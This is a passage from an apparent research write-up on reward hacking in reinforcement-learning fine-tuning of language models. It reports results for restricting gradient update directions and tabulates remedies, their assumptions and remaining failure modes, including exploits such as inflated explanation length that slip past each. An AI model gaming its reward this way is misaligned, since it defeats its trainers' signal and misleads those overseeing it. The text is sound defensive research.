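| One direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

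The restricted runs kept their true reward, while all the others lost it completely. The method discards part of every gradient, so some of the difference may come from the policy learning the exploit more slowly. With one direction, the proxy reward stayed below the level that indicated hacking for at least 400 steps. With five or ten, the policy avoided hacking for about 200 steps. More directions give the policy more room to learn both the task and the exploit.

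Deng, Huang and colleagues describe the study as preliminary and offer no theorem. The objective still favours the loophole, so the method works only while the exploit requires changes outside the permitted directions. An exploit that exaggerates behaviour learned from the clean examples, such as writing longer explanations, might require only permitted changes.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Assumption | Guarantee | Remaining failure |
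|---|---|---|---|
| Larger β | None | Shorter movement along the same path | Leaves the reward error and the turning point where they were |
| HedgeTune | A representative sample with true scores, and a single turning point | Finds the best stopping point | Can do no better than the best point on the path |
| Averaged reward models | Independent errors that average zero at every response | Gap to the ideal policy shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/2) | Errors that the models share |
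| Chi-squared penalty | Small average error on base responses, and good responses that are not too rare | Loss of order ε√C with a well-chosen β | Holds back rare good responses, and exploits return at small β |
| Ceiling on the reward | A ceiling near the score where quality stops rising | The KL-penalised objective has a maximum | Errors below the ceiling |
| Robust regret | Total error per prompt within a known budget | Smallest worst-case regret within that budget | Wrong rankings, and drift in long training |
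| Removing suspect features | Known examples of each kind of hacking | None | Exploits that nobody has noticed |
| Fresh comparisons | Labelers who recognise the exploit | None without further assumptions | Shared human errors, cost and new exploits |
| Restricted update directions | Clean examples, and exploits that need other directions | None | Exploits within the permitted directions |
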